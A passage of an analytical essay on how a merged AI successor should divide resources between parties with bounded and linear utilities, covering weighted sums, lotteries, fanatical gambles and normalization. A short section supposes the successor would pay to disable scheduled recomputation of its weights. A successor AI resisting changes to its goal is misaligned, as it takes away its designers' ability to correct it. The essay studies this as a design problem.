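Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a single person with several wants. Returns to self-interested spending usually diminish quickly, whereas returns to altruistic spending diminish slowly or not at all, so a sufficiently rich person should spend almost everything on altruistic aims. The essay's figures for billionaires give this prediction little support so far. They give away roughly $50 billion a year, while a 5% return on their combined wealth of about $16 trillion would be $800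 billion. This is possibly because returns to some self-interested spending also diminish slowly. For example, a person may want ever more copies of themselves, or more monuments than a rival has. By the theorem, the least curved preference eventually gets nearly everything, but people's behaviour at today's level of wealth doesn't always show which preference that is.

### Logarithmic utilities and constant shares

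With logarithmic utility (curvature 1), the best division satisfies w_1/x_1 = w_2/x_2, so each party's share of the resources equals its share of the weights, however large the total. A merger with weights of 60 and 40 gives the parties 60% and 40% of the resources at both R = 2 and R = 200 billion. Weights translate directly into resource shares only for logarithmic utilities.

If both parties have some other common curvature c, their shares still don't change with growth, but they no longer match the weights. The ratio of their resources is

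x_1/x_2 = (w_1/w_2)^(1/c).

A party with four times the other's weight gets twice as much as the other at curvature 2, and 16 times as much at curvature 0.5.

These results assume that the parties have the same beliefs. Suppose instead that two parties with logarithmic utility and equal weights disagree about whether a new technology will work. The first gives it an 80% chance and the second gives it 20%. A successor that respects both sets of beliefs lets them bet by multiplying each party's fixed weight by the probability that party gave to what actually happens. The first party then receives 80% of the resources if the technology works and 20% if it fails.

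Wilson's main result tied the ability of groups with differing beliefs to act as syndicates to linear sharing rules, under which each member's payoff rises in a straight line with the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected this in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showing that linear rules are sufficient but are necessary only for syndicates that can be arbitrarily decomposed.

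### Technology that makes resources more useful to one party

New technology may leave the amount of resources unchanged but increase what a party can do with them. Suppose one unit of resources buys a_1 units of value for the first party and a_2 for the second. With power utilities, the first party's utility from x_1 units of resources is

(a_1 × x_1)^(1−c) / (1−c) = a_1^(1−c) × x_1^(1−c) / (1−c).

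The technology therefore has the same effect on the division as multiplying the party's weight by a_1^(1−c). If both parties have curvature c, the ratio of their resources becomes

x_1/x_2 = (w_1/w_2)^(1/c) × (a_1/a_2)^((1−c)/c).

An improvement that lets the first party get more value from each unit of resources has two opposing effects on its share. The higher return is a reason to give the party more resources, but the party also gets more value from what it already has, so further value adds less to its utility. The party's share rises if curvature is below 1, where the first effect is stronger, and falls if curvature is above 1, where the second is stronger. With logarithmic utility, the effects cancel.

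The table shows what happens when the first party's productivity doubles. Before the change, two parties with equal weights each have 50 units of resources, and each unit produces one unit of value.

| Curvature | First party's resources | First party's value | Second party's resources and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88.9 | 177.8 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 133.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
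| 2 | 41.4 | 82.8 | 58.6 |
| 4 | 37.3 | 74.6 | 62.7 |

The party whose technology improves always gains value, even when it loses resources. The other party gains if curvature is above 1 and loses if curvature is below 1. So when curvature is below 1, a party to a merger has a reason to oppose research that would help only its partner, even though fixed weights protect it from losing anything when resources grow.

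Linear utility is the limit as curvature approaches zero, where the exponent (1−c)/c becomes infinite. If two linear parties have weights of 1 and 1.01, the successor gives everything to the second. If the first party's technology then improves by 2%, each unit of resources adds 1.02 to the weighted sum when it goes to the first party and 1.01 when it goes to the second, so the first party gets everything. Shares are still very sensitive to technology when curvature is small. With equal weights and a curvature of 0.01, the same 2% improvement raises the first party's share from 50% to 88%.

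In the running example, growth in resources does not hurt B, but improvements in L's technology do. If each unit of resources gives L utility of a instead of 1, B's allotment becomes the logarithm of 2.31/a. The allotment falls to 0.43 units at a = 1.5 and to 0.15 at a = 2, where B's utility is 0.14, compared with 0.57 at a = 1. B gets nothing once a reaches 2.31.

But an improvement in B's technology can benefit both parties. If each unit becomes twice as useful to B, B's allotment falls to 0.77 units while its utility rises to 0.78, and L receives the 0.07 units B gives up. Doubling the usefulness of resources for both parties has the same effect as doubling the resources. B then receives 0.42 units, which are as useful to it as 0.84 units were before.

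### Drawing the weights by lottery

Even without new technology, a weighted sum can't be relied on to divide resources between two parties whose utilities are linear in resources. One remedy is to draw the weights at random before the merger, which is also what made the merger of Dai's two AIs with 60% goals work. In forum discussions of merging AIs, one proposal is for the parties to bargain over the draw's probabilities.

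For example, two equally productive linear parties might agree to a lottery that gives the first party nearly all the weight with 60% probability and the second nearly all the weight with 40% probability. Their expected resources are 1.2 and 0.8 units at R = 2, and 120 and 80 units at R = 200, so their expected shares stay the same as resources grow. A 2% improvement in either party's technology doesn't change who gets the resources either, because the weights after the lottery are too far apart. The losing party should still keep a tiny positive weight, so that the successor helps it when it can do so without taking anything from the winner.

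The parties have to hold the lottery before the successor starts maximizing, or build it in as a separate instruction. A weighted sum assigns a coin flip the average value of its two outcomes, so the successor never strictly prefers a flip to the better of the two. Smith notes that many critics think a weighted sum fails to capture equity for a group, and the lack of any preference for a fair draw is part of that complaint. The loser would want another draw, but it has already handed over its resources and can't force one. Drawing early also has some advantage, because the successor can then direct all its research towards technology that helps the winner, instead of developing technology for both parties and abandoning half of it.

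When returns diminish, a compromise can give both sides more than a lottery would. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so an even chance of victory is worth 50. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the diversity of species than about the number of insects. A compromise that removes 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, might be worth about 60 to both sides.

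At R = 200, L and B also both do better with weights fixed by range at R = 2 than with an even lottery for complete control, even though those weights leave B far below its maximum utility. The lottery gives L an expected 100 units and B an expected utility of 0.5, while the fixed weights give L 199.2 units and B a utility of 0.57.

Some agents would rather gamble for all the resources than split them. Tomasik imagines one that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. If M is all the matter available, half of it is worth M²/4 to this agent, while a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2. The Borch–Wilson rule doesn't apply to two such agents, because the division that equalizes their weighted marginal utilities minimizes the weighted sum of their utilities. Tomasik thinks agents of this kind are rare.

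### Uses of resources that serve both parties

So far, every unit of resources has gone to one party or the other. Technology may also let one use serve both, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. For example, if one moral view values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, a society whose members are both blissful and wise could satisfy both. Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even though the best use on one view is mostly worthless on the other.

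Suppose two linear parties each get 1 unit of value from a unit of resources used entirely for their own purposes. A hybrid use of that unit gives them h_1 and h_2. With equal weights, the successor chooses the hybrid only if h_1 + h_2 is greater than 1. If the hybrid gives each party 0.9, each gets 90% of its maximum, compared with 50% under an equal split. If it gives each party 0.4, an equal split is better for both.

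A good hybrid also makes the outcome less sensitive to the weights. If the hybrid gives each party 0.9, the successor chooses it at any weight ratio between about 0.11 and 9, so a 2% improvement in one party's technology no longer moves all the resources. If it gives each party only 0.55, the range narrows to 0.82–1.22.

Forethought considers large mutual gains especially unlikely between views that are linear in resources and do not discount the future. On such a view, the best use of resources is the one that produces the most value per unit, and this use is probably very specific. If two views have different specific optima, anything that partly serves both is likely to be far from the best on each, which makes h_1 and h_2 small. Views that appear similar may have even less to gain from each other. In one of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob want to worship different deities, while Claudia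 mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can't find an activity that worships both deities in the way each wants, and either would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia.

Better technology may also reduce the value of existing hybrids. Today, people with very different values agree on goods such as health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. Forethought expects this agreement to break down as people become able to optimize for more specific goals. For example, a life designed for the greatest pleasure may have little in common with one designed to satisfy the most preferences.

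Suppose the value of a specialized use triples from 1 to 3 for both linear parties, while the hybrid improves only from 0.9 to 1.2. Per unit of resources, the hybrid now adds 2.4 to an equally weighted sum and a specialized use adds 3, so the successor abandons the hybrid. An equal split would give each party 1.5 per unit of total resources, up from 0.9. But if the first party's weight is even slightly higher, it receives 3 per unit and the second party falls from 0.9 to nothing.

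Linear parties can still benefit from valuing resources differently. Suppose the first party gets 3 units of value from a star system with rocky planets and 1 from any other system, while the second gets 1 from a system with rocky planets and 3 from any other. At any weight ratio between one-third and 3, the successor gives each party the systems it values more. If an expedition finds only systems with rocky planets, the first party gets all of them, and only a large change in the weights would alter that.

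Hybrids can benefit B far more than they can benefit another linear party. Suppose each unit the successor uses for L also benefits B as much as 0.05 units used directly for B. At R = 200, these by-products are worth 10 units to B and bring it to over 99.99% of its maximum. The successor can then use all 200 units for L while the weight ratio stays at 2.31.

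## Do resource-linear parties come to dominate bounded ones?

When the weights are fixed, L receives every additional unit of resources and B receives none. This suggests a general claim: as resources grow, parties with resource-linear utility come to dominate parties with bounded utility. The argument has four premises:

- The successor uses each unit of resources where it adds most to the weighted sum.
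- Another unit always adds the same amount to L's utility, but it adds less and less to B's.
- Beyond some total, another unit therefore adds more to the weighted sum if L receives it.
- Resources grow far beyond that total.

The conclusion is that L ends up with nearly everything, and the successor acts almost as if L had built it alone.

### Which parts of the claim hold

Maximizing a weighted sum puts resources where they add most to the sum, and the weights affect only how soon L overtakes B. As resources grow, L's share of the total approaches 100% whether the parties fix the weights or recalculate them by range, and L receives nearly all of each additional unit. The main exception is a merger in which B's alternative to merging also improves as resources grow. For example, if each party would keep half of the resources without a merger, B holds at least half at R = 200 under both the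 Nash and Mutual Worth solutions.

B's fraction of its own maximum is a different matter. The successor stops giving B resources when e^y equals the weight ratio, so if there is enough for both parties,

U_B = 1 − 1/(weight ratio).

The total R does not appear in this formula. It affects only how much L must give up for B to reach a given level.

| B's utility | Weight ratio needed | B's resources | Share of 200 units | Share of 200 billion units |
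|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 1.2% | 1 part in 87 billion |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 | 2.3% | 1 part in 43 billion |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 4.6% | 1 part in 22 billion |

As resources grow, satisfying B takes a smaller share of them, but B's utility still stays at 0.57 when the ratio is fixed at 2.31. If the parties set the ratio at 100 or more, B does very well even though its share of the resources shrinks toward zero.

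### Dividing the universe

Forethought describes a case in which most people hold common-sense moral views and a smaller group accepts total utilitarianism. On the common-sense views, a flourishing civilization of ordinary size achieves most of the possible value, so the majority could turn the Milky Way into its utopia and leave all the other accessible galaxies to the utilitarians. Each group would then get a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

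The utilitarians give up very little. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so Forethought calculates that, on a linear view, an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. The utilitarians could obtain nearly all the galaxies even as a small minority with little power, because the majority has little use for those galaxies. L's enormous share would then reflect how little B wants what L receives, and B could have agreed to the division freely.

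Whether a merged agent would choose this division depends on its weights. Suppose that all galaxies are alike and that the Milky Way alone would bring B to 99% of its ceiling, so one galaxy equals 4.6 units in the running example. With the weights fixed at a ratio of 2.31, the merged agent would give B less than a fifth of the Milky Way. With weights set by range over all 20 billion galaxies, it would give B about five and a half galaxies.

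Forethought recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to easily satisfied views, since this could achieve a near-best future according to many of them while taking very little from other views. Forethought's essay adds in a footnote that how important this is depends on how bounded and unbounded views are normalized. So L has a good reason to agree, because it gives up so little, but that doesn't determine how much B's satisfaction should count.

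The idea predates the essay. In 2013, Tomasik suggested that some deep ecologists might accept lifelike robot animals whose capacity to suffer switches off when a predator eats them, or virtual-reality simulations of wildlife without the suffering. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, quote MacAskill's remark that part of civilization could pursue art and flourishing while large parts of the rest pursued pure bliss. Similarly, a forum commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* expected a single person's selfish desires to saturate almost immediately, leaving the remaining resources for the welfare of other minds.

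Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025) works out the division in more detail. It contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children and enjoying the admiration of friends, with "exotic" ones, such as maximizing total wellbeing. Mundane values concern resources near Earth in space and time, and modest amounts satisfy them. Exotic values scale with resources, including those in distant galaxies and the far future. Under Nardo's proposal, each kind of value is satisfied to about 99% of its maximum.

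Nardo gives this outcome a likelihood of about 5%, by multiplying four rough probabilities:

- 75% that resources go to the values that care about them most
- 50% that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the allocation happens
- 45% that they still favour different resources by then
- 30% that the allocation lasts

A footnote gives an example where mundane and exotic values each start with half of the nearby resources and half of the distant ones. All the nearby resources together are worth 100 on the mundane scale and 1 on the exotic scale, while all the distant resources are worth 1 on the mundane scale and 100 on the exotic scale. The equal split gives each side 50.5. Both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give all the nearby resources to the mundane side and all the distant ones to the exotic side, so each side gets 100.

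Both utilities are linear, as with the earlier star systems, so the gain doesn't come from a ceiling on either one. A weighted sum would choose the same division at any weight ratio between 0.01 and 100. In the running example, L and B want the same resource, so the division can change with the weights.

### Bounded parties that are expensive to satisfy

A party with bounded utility may still need a large share of the resources to reach its maximum. The threshold party described earlier had bounded utility, but it needed 199 of the 200 units to get any utility at all.

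Some bounded parties also care about what happens to resources they don't own. Forethought considers a view that applies one bounded function to all the good things in the universe and another to all the bad things, then adds the results. Suppose that using one star system well or badly brings the relevant function halfway to its limit, and that each further system halves the remaining distance. If a civilization uses one of its 10^22 star systems badly and the rest well, the total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it uses ten badly, the total is about 0.001. Giving a party with this view its own galaxy would hardly help, because its utility depends on what L does with every other galaxy.

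Conflicts can be just as hard when very few physical resources are at stake. In the comments on *Stratified Utopia*, Nardo mentions people who would mourn if nobody rebuilt the Temple in Jerusalem and others who would mourn if its rebuilding destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Giving them more galaxies would not satisfy either group. Nardo also has no good answer for a party whose utility is −1 if there is any suffering on Earth and 0 otherwise, but considers such preferences rare.

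People who want higher status than their rivals might never be satisfied either, although Nardo thinks they would mostly compete for scarce resources near Earth. The argument that parties can be satisfied with few resources therefore applies to those that want a modest amount for themselves and don't care how others use the rest.

### Gambles that risk everything

Even a party of that kind can lose nearly everything when the successor takes risks. Suppose the successor has 200 units and the weight ratio is still 2.31. The successor can stake either all its resources or none on a gamble with a 1% chance of 30,000 units and a 99% chance of nothing.

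If the successor refuses the bet, L receives 199.16 units and B has a utility of 0.57. With a weight of 1 on L and 2.31 on B, the weighted sum is 199.16 + 2.31 × 0.57, or about 200.5. If it accepts and wins, L receives 29,999.16 units, B's utility is again 0.57, and the sum is about 30,000.5. Losing leaves nothing for anyone, so with a 1% chance of winning, the expected value of accepting is about 300, and the successor accepts. L's expected resources rise by half, while B's expected utility falls from 0.57 to 0.006.

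The successor's gambles are a stronger argument for domination than L's growing share of resources. Safe growth leaves B no better or worse off, but when the successor gambles for growth, B shares the risk of ruin and gains nothing from a win.

The successor accepts this gamble at any ratio of B's weight to L's below about 107. At a ratio of 200 it refuses, but it would accept if the prize were larger than about 39,200 units. However high the fixed ratio, the successor will risk everything for a large enough prize, because B's stake in the weighted sum can't exceed B's weight, while L's stake grows with the prize.

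Repeated small advantages have the same effect. Suppose the successor can repeatedly flip a coin that has a 51% chance of doubling all its resources and a 49% chance of destroying them. Ten flips raise L's expected resources from about 199 to 244 units, but the probability that anything remains is 0.12%. B's expected utility is then 0.0007.

B fares better if the successor can stake only part of its resources. Suppose that, as before, each unit staked has a 1% chance of returning 150 units. The successor then keeps 0.43 units and gives them to B if the gamble fails. B's expected utility is 0.35, still well below 0.57 but far above 0.006. If a winning unit returned more than about 230 units, the successor would stake everything. The greatest danger to B therefore comes from projects that put everything at risk at once, such as a technology that might cause extinction.

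### Fanaticism and the impossibility results

Philosophers call it fanatical to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous gain to a certain and very good outcome. Forethought gives the example of choosing between a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is far better. Even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would be worth only one 20-billionth of the best future, so a 0.001% chance of the best future is worth 200,000 times as much as that society.

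If L's utility has no upper limit and L's weight is positive, the weighted sum has no upper limit either, so the merged agent inherits L's willingness to accept very long odds for a large enough prize. Adding a bounded party changes the merged agent's choices when stakes are modest, but it can't remove that willingness.

Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* shows that utilities without a limit also lead to a contradiction. His proof needs an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. For L, these could be 1, 3, 9 and 27 units, and so on. Consider a lottery with these chances:

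- ½ of nothing
- ¼ of 1 unit
- ⅛ of 3 units
- 1/16 of 9 units, with each later prize half as likely and three times as large

We can replace each result with a coin flip. Nothing becomes an even chance of 1 unit, and any other prize becomes an even chance of a prize three times as large. L prefers every one of these replacements to the original result. The chance of 1 unit is now half of ½, or ¼, the chance of 3 units is half of ¼, or ⅛, and so on. The chance of nothing is still ½. The new lottery is identical to the old one, so L prefers the lottery to itself.

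A successor with a weight ratio of 2.31 would also prefer every replacement and reach the same contradiction. B would refuse every replacement except the first, because tripling a prize of 1 unit or more doesn't compensate B for a 50% chance of losing it.

The proof uses a dominance principle: if each part of one lottery is better than the corresponding part of another, the whole lottery is better. It doesn't assume that the agent can compare all lotteries, or even that its preferences are transitive. Christiano notes that the argument is very similar to one by Beckstead and Thomas in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. According to him, they derive a contradiction from transitivity and "recklessness", roughly a willingness to accept arbitrarily long odds for a large enough prize.

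Christiano thinks rejecting unbounded utilities is by far the easiest solution, but he concedes it isn't clear an agent can reject its own preferences. One alternative is to treat all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable. An agent whose expected utility is already infinite would then be indifferent to receiving an extra dollar in every possible world, which Christiano finds unsatisfying.

Another, which he considers worse, is to ignore small probabilities. Suppose the successor ignores chances below 1%, and a coin flip decides which choice it will face. Under plan A, heads leads to the gamble on 30,000 units and tails to a guaranteed 201 units. Under plan B, it gets 200 units either way. After the flip, plan A is better whichever way the coin lands. Before the flip, however, the chance of winning 30,000 units is only 0.5%, so the successor ignores it and chooses plan B.

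Several commenters preferred to restrict the lotteries. They argued that unbounded utility causes no contradiction if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough to keep every expected utility finite. Christiano replied that his beliefs about the number of happy people in the universe don't meet this condition.

Even if the restriction is reasonable and avoids the contradiction, it doesn't protect B from fanatical choices. The gamble on 30,000 units has only two outcomes and a finite expected value, so it satisfies every condition the commenters proposed.

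Forethought observes that a person can hold a linear view of value and still accept a rule against fanatical gambles. In a merger, the parties would have to add that rule to the successor's goal, since it doesn't follow from a weighted sum.

### What protecting B would cost L

The parties could protect B by reserving some resources for it, by capping L's utility, or by dividing the resources instead of merging. The table compares these remedies at R = 200, both when the successor must stake everything on the gamble and when it can choose how much to stake. The reserve is 4.6 units, enough to bring B to 99% of its ceiling. The cap replaces L's utility with 1,000 × (1 − e^(−x/1,000)), which is almost linear for small amounts but never exceeds 1,000. The weight ratio stays at 2.31.

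| | L's expected resources, all or nothing | L's expected resources, adjustable stake | B's expected utility, all or nothing | B's expected utility, adjustable stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 300 | 299 | 0.006 | 0.35 |
| Reserve of 4.6 units for B | 195 | 293 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cap on L's utility | 199 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Equal division | 100 | 150 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reserve requires the smallest sacrifice of the remedies when the stake is adjustable. L gives up about 2% of its expected resources, and this share shrinks towards zero as the total grows. At R = 2 the parties don't have 4.6 units to set aside, so they would have to begin with a smaller reserve or fund it from growth.

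When the successor must stake everything, the reserve prevents it from accepting the gamble, which reduces L's expected resources by about a third. A reserve also fails if a project could destroy it along with everything else. Sandberg and Manheim mention the extreme case of a decision that triggers the collapse of space-time. The parties could forbid the successor to endanger the reserve, but nearly every action carries some risk, so they would have to agree on how much is acceptable.

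The cap works even against disasters that no reserve would survive, because it changes which gambles the successor wants to take. At R = 200, L loses almost nothing from the cap unless a favourable gamble appears. At R = 10,000, the capped utility is so close to its limit that the successor would accept a chance to double its resources only if the risk of losing everything were below about 1 in 22,000, whereas L would accept any risk below 50%. A higher cap would make the successor willing to take more risks, but it would also expose B to more gambles.

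L might also object to the cap in principle. One comment on Christiano's post quotes the maxim that "the utility function is not up for grabs." On this view, an agent that wants ever more resources has no reason to pretend otherwise.

Equal division fully protects B from L's gambles, but at R = 200 it gives L only about half of what L would receive under the merger. Most of B's 100 units are almost worthless to B. With only one kind of resource, L has nothing to offer B in exchange for them.

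Trade can reduce this waste when the parties value different resources. *Stratified Utopia* cites the philosopher Harry Lloyd's property-rights approach to moral uncertainty (2022), in which moral views trade resources as if in a market. Forethought expects most such bargaining to happen before people settle distant galaxies, so the parties would trade options and claims on resources nobody has reached yet.

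Dividing the resources also leaves two agents that must enforce their agreement. Nardo gives the lowest of the four probabilities to an allocation persisting, because contracts may not bind distant successors and attack may prove easier than defence. A merger with a reserve for B avoids this problem.

### Where the categories blur

The argument for domination treats "bounded" and "linear" as fixed types. In practice, the difference depends on how much a party can obtain.

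A bounded party behaves almost linearly if its ceiling is far away. Suppose B's utility were 1 − e^(−y/1,000,000). Its 200th unit would then add 99.98% as much utility as its first. If the parties set weights by range at R = 2, B receives about 1 unit and keeps only that unit when the total reaches 200. It then has about 0.5% of the utility it would get from all 200 units, so a small share still doesn't come close to satisfying it, despite its ceiling and the growth in resources. But if its weight were 0.02% higher, the successor would give it all 200 units.

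Forethought thinks most bounded moral views are almost linear in practice. If a view limits the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and a curved function is almost straight over so small a range. A view can avoid this only if it limits the value of the difference humanity makes and the limit is low enough for humanity to approach. One problem with such views is that they can rank one option above another even when the second is at least as likely to bring the universe's value up to any given level.

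Physics may in turn limit a linear party. Sandberg and Manheim argue that the value any decision can affect is finite unless current physics is wrong in fundamental ways. At 2% annual growth, the world economy would grow by a factor of 10^860 in 100,000 years, but the speed of light would confine humanity to the Milky Way in that time. The volume people can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so economic growth must eventually become much slower than exponential. Over even longer periods, the expansion of the universe makes the total amount people can reach finite.

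A finite maximum rules out the endless series of prizes in Christiano's proof. It also prevents range normalization from giving L zero weight, as it would if L's range were infinite. But it does little to limit gambling. An agent with L's preferences that controlled one of 20 billion galaxies would risk it for any chance better than 1 in 20 billion of getting them all.

The limit itself is also uncertain. In a forum discussion of *The Upper Limit of Value*, a commenter gave a probability above 0.1% to physics being wrong in a way that allows infinities. That would make expected value infinite again, and the commenter thought 0.1% was too large to ignore. Sandberg and Manheim accept that the probability isn't zero, but reply that such infinities are conditional on mistaken physics and may be irrelevant to decisions. An agent that only multiplies utilities by probabilities would need an additional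 rule to ignore them.

The most practical difficulty is that a party may appear bounded only because it is poor. Forethought describes people with quasilinear utility, which is the sum of a curved function of one good and a linear function of another. For example, party Q's utility could be 10 × (1 − e^(−s)) + t, where s is what it spends on itself and t is what it spends on a cause. Q spends its first 2.3 units on itself and the rest on the cause, where each unit adds exactly 1 to its utility.

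At R = 2, Q behaves exactly like B. The table shows how each would fare at R = 200 in a merger with L, under the Nash solution with disagreement at (0, 0) and under weights fixed by range at R = 2.

| | Resources at R = 2 | Resources at R = 200 | Fraction of own maximum at R = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, Nash | 0.79 | 5.28 | 99.5% |
| Q, Nash | 0.79 | 96.7 | 50% |
| B, fixed weights | 0.84 | 0.84 | 57% |
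| Q, fixed weights | 0.84 | 0.84 | 2.7% |

The parties' choices at R = 2 would not have distinguished Q from B. If Q accepted fixed weights, or a reserve just large enough to satisfy its wants at the time, L would get almost everything Q later came to value. Forethought similarly argues that people with such preferences might get most of what they want if they Nash bargained today, but not if they did so after becoming very rich.

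Nardo's evidence that mundane values are limited is mostly introspective: the part of a person that enjoys parties doesn't get excited on learning that the universe is ten times larger. Nardo admits this evidence may be unreliable, since people think about the universe abstractly and might behave differently if they faced a concrete choice about distant galaxies. They might also tell AI systems to make them as much money as possible, which would turn limited desires into an unlimited demand for resources.

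## Fixed, recomputed or conditional weights

Q does badly under fixed weights because the parties set them at R = 2 and never revisit them. They could instead recompute the weights whenever the feasible set changes, or agree at the start on conditional weights, a schedule of which weights apply in which circumstances. To compare these arrangements, suppose that the parties keep to whatever they agreed, even when one would later do better by backing out.

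### Rescaling for each decision

The most extreme way to recompute is to rescale every party's utility for each decision, using only the options available in that decision, as Lockhart's principle for moral theories does. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls this approach narrow normalization, a term borrowed from Sen. Broad normalization sets one scale for all the decisions an agent might face, for example by giving every party the same expected range over all the sets of options that might come up.

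Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every narrow method can lead to circular choices. Suppose three parties have merged and assign these utilities to three projects:

| | Share of power | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First party | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second party | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Third party | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two projects are available, narrow rescaling puts each party's favourite at 1 and the other project at 0, however far apart the original utilities were. The project whose supporters have more power therefore wins. Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, because the first and third parties prefer it. Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4. A successor that holds X would pay a small fee to swap it for Y, another to swap Y for Z, and another to swap Z for X, so it would hold X again after paying three fees.

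If all three projects are available, range normalization gives X a total of 0.45, Y 0.5 and Z 0.55, so the successor chooses Z. If Y then becomes unavailable, a successor using a narrow method switches to X. If it instead kept the scale set by all three projects, it would prefer Z to Y and Y to X in every comparison.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord regard the cycle as a reason against narrow methods, though not necessarily a decisive one. They are more concerned that narrow methods can't treat one decision as mattering more to a party than another decision. Whether to tell a lie may be a minor question for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian, but a narrow method treats it as equally important to both.

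With only two parties, choices between pairs of options can't form a cycle, because the party with more power wins every disagreement. But this makes the other problem worse, since a party with 49% of the power would lose every such disagreement, even those vital to it and trivial to its partner.

Broad normalization is much harder to apply, since it requires knowing roughly where an option lies among all the options an agent might ever face. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that they are proposing a standard for correct decisions rather than a practical method for making them. Parties to a merger can't set the difficulty aside so easily, because they have to build a working agent.

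### Research that changes the weights

The parties could also recompute the weights only when growth or new technology changes what the successor could achieve. This protects B from some of the losses that fixed weights would cause. Suppose a new technology at R = 200 makes each unit of resources twice as useful to L. If the ratio stays at 200, B's allotment falls from 5.30 units to 4.61. If the successor recomputes the weights by range, L's range doubles, L's weight halves, and B keeps its 5.30 units.

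But recomputing gives the parties a new reason to care about research, because a discovery can change the weights even if the successor never uses it. Suppose researchers at R = 200 might discover an indivisible project that uses all 200 units, gives L a utility of 400 and leaves B with nothing.

- With the ratio fixed at 200, the existing division has a weighted sum of 194.7 + 200 × 0.995 = 393.7. The project yields 400, so the successor chooses it and B loses everything.
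- With recomputed weights, L's best outcome is now 400, so the ratio rises to 400. The best division then gives B 5.99 units and L 194.0, for a sum of about 593. The project still yields only 400, and the successor rejects it.

Under fixed weights, B would want to block the research. Under recomputed weights, B would want to hasten the discovery, and L would want to block the research because it loses 0.7 units to a project that the successor won't carry out.

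A better project wouldn't help L. On the zero-one scale, giving L its best outcome and B nothing is worth exactly 1. A division that almost satisfies B and leaves something for L is worth slightly more. The successor would therefore reject the project even if it were worth 200 billion to L, and L's allotment would fall to 174 units.

Discoveries about the world can have similar effects. In the earlier example of a unique site, L controls the site at R = 200 but loses it when the range grows to 200 billion. If a telescope might reveal those resources long before anyone could reach them, L would have a reason to oppose building it.

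The successor may also resist recomputation. At R = 2 it maximizes a sum with a ratio of 2.31. By that standard, growth to 200 units is worth 200.5 if the ratio stays fixed, but only 197.0 if it later rises to 200. The successor would give up as much as 3.5 units to disable the recomputation, unless the parties designed its goal so that it had no reason to.

### Agreeing before or after uncertainty resolves

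Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord base the measure over options on a person's fundamental prior because they want a scale that never changes. A scale based on her current beliefs, which may seem more natural, would change as she learned and made decisions. She might then have to choose an option knowing that she would wish she had chosen another once she had chosen it. A fundamental prior avoids this, but the parties must find a way to assign probabilities to technologies that nobody has yet imagined.

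*Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (Myerson, 1981) gives a more general argument for fixed weights. Suppose a coin flip will determine which of two feasible sets the parties face. They can apply their rule after the flip to the set they get, or before the flip to the set of all possible plans. If the rule never selects an outcome on which everyone could improve, and gives the parties the same expected utilities either way, it must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights.

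The Nash solution fails this test. Suppose that R is equally likely to be 2 or 200 and that disagreement gives both parties 0.

| | B's resources, R = 2 | B's resources, R = 200 | L's expected resources | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash after the flip | 0.79 | 5.28 | 97.97 | 0.77 |
| Nash before the flip | 2 | 4.66 | 97.67 | 0.93 |
| Another possible plan | 2 | 4 | 98.00 | 0.92 |

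L prefers to wait and B prefers to agree early, but the plan in the last row is better for both than waiting. If they bargain after the flip, the weight ratio is 2.21 in the small world and 196 in the large one. B would give up more than one unit in the large world for another unit in the small one, but by then the parties know which world they are in and can no longer make that trade. A successor with a fixed ratio of 105 makes the trade for them. Whether it decides before or after the flip, it gives B both units in the small world and 4.66 of the 200 units in the large one.

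Myerson also considers a weaker condition, concavity, under which no party ever loses by agreeing early. The only rules that satisfy it along with Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives are those with fixed weights and egalitarian rules, which equalize the parties' gains. In the same example, equal gains in the original utility units give each party an expected utility of about 0.86 if they wait and 0.93 if they agree early. Both would want to agree early, but the result still depends on when they agree.

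For two parties, Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) identify exactly which rules meet Myerson's linearity condition and never select an outcome that both parties could improve on. These rules maximize a weighted sum and break ties in an egalitarian way. Two equally productive parties with linear utilities and equal weights would need the tie-breaking rule.

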